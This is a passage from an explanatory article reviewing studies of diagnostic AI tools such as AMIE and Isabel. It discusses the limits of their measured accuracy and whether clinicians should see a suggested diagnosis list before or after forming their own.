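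The researchers also compared AMIE's list with the diagnosis in each patient's chart eight weeks later. Among the 98 patients who completed the appointment, AMIE's first suggestion was right in 55 cases, one of its first three in 73, and one of its first seven in 88. As with the published puzzles, many of the correct diagnoses appeared below the first entry.

These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. If a clinician read "sinusitis" on AMIE's list, accepted it and ordered no test, the chart would later count as evidence that AMIE was right. The reviewers who extracted the diagnoses didn't see AMIE's output, but the clinicians who wrote the notes could have seen it.

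The same problem affects a comparison in which other physicians rated AMIE's differentials and the clinicians' as similar in quality. The clinicians could read AMIE's list before making their own, so the two lists were not independent.

The study can't establish whether anyone diagnosed better because of the list, since that would require a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians did not receive it. It also doesn't test the alternatives separately, because clinicians received them together with a detailed history, which may have been more useful. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the material.

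### Before or after the physician's own diagnosis

The Boston clinicians received a list before meeting the patient, while the ophthalmologists saw one only after committing to a diagnosis. The timing can change how a doctor uses the list. If the breathless patient's doctor sees "heart failure" before she examines him, she may check his ankles for swelling and listen for fluid in both lungs. If she sees it after she has left the bedside, she has to go back or interpret the findings she already has.

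Hautz and colleagues argue for showing physicians a diagnosis list early, because physicians form their first ideas within moments and these ideas affect which information they collect. They cite an experiment in which 190 students, residents and practising physicians diagnosed 16 written cases with Isabel Pro. Participants produced significantly better differentials when they used it early than when they used it late. This result concerns the quality of the differential, which can improve without changing the diagnosis a doctor acts on.

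Harada and colleagues cite two randomized trials from 2015 by Kostopoulou and colleagues, one of which used computer-simulated patients. In both trials, early suggestions made family doctors' diagnoses more accurate. Harada and colleagues also warn that a physician who has already settled on a diagnosis may accept only suggestions that agree with it.

The argument for showing the list later is that an early list may replace the physician's own thinking. Most of the interns in the Dokkyo trial said they looked at the list soon after reading the case, while most residents and attending physicians wrote down their own ideas first. Giving everyone a list at the start therefore doesn't mean that everyone will use it then. In 25.0% of the interns' answers, every diagnosis was a wrong one from the list, compared with 12.5% of the residents' answers and 9.4% of the attending physicians'. Interns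 also knew less medicine, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference was due to timing.

For practical reasons, researchers often show the diagnosis list after participants have made an initial decision. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, 76 doctors and medical students recorded their decisions on simulated cases, consulted Isabel and then recorded their decisions again. McDuff and colleagues and Sevgi and colleagues used the same order. This order makes beneficial and harmful switches visible, but it may underestimate the benefit of a tool that works mainly by prompting better questions. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* reports that in an older, broadly similar experiment with the programs QMR and Iliad, participants added a correct diagnosis in only 6.5% of episodes.

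A doctor could get some of the benefit of both by writing down two or three possible diagnoses after hearing the patient's complaint, then reading the software's list before completing the examination. The software should produce its list without seeing the doctor's, since a clinician's suggestions can influence a language model's output. *DDX-BRO* used a similar order, but its residents had already examined the patient when the list appeared.
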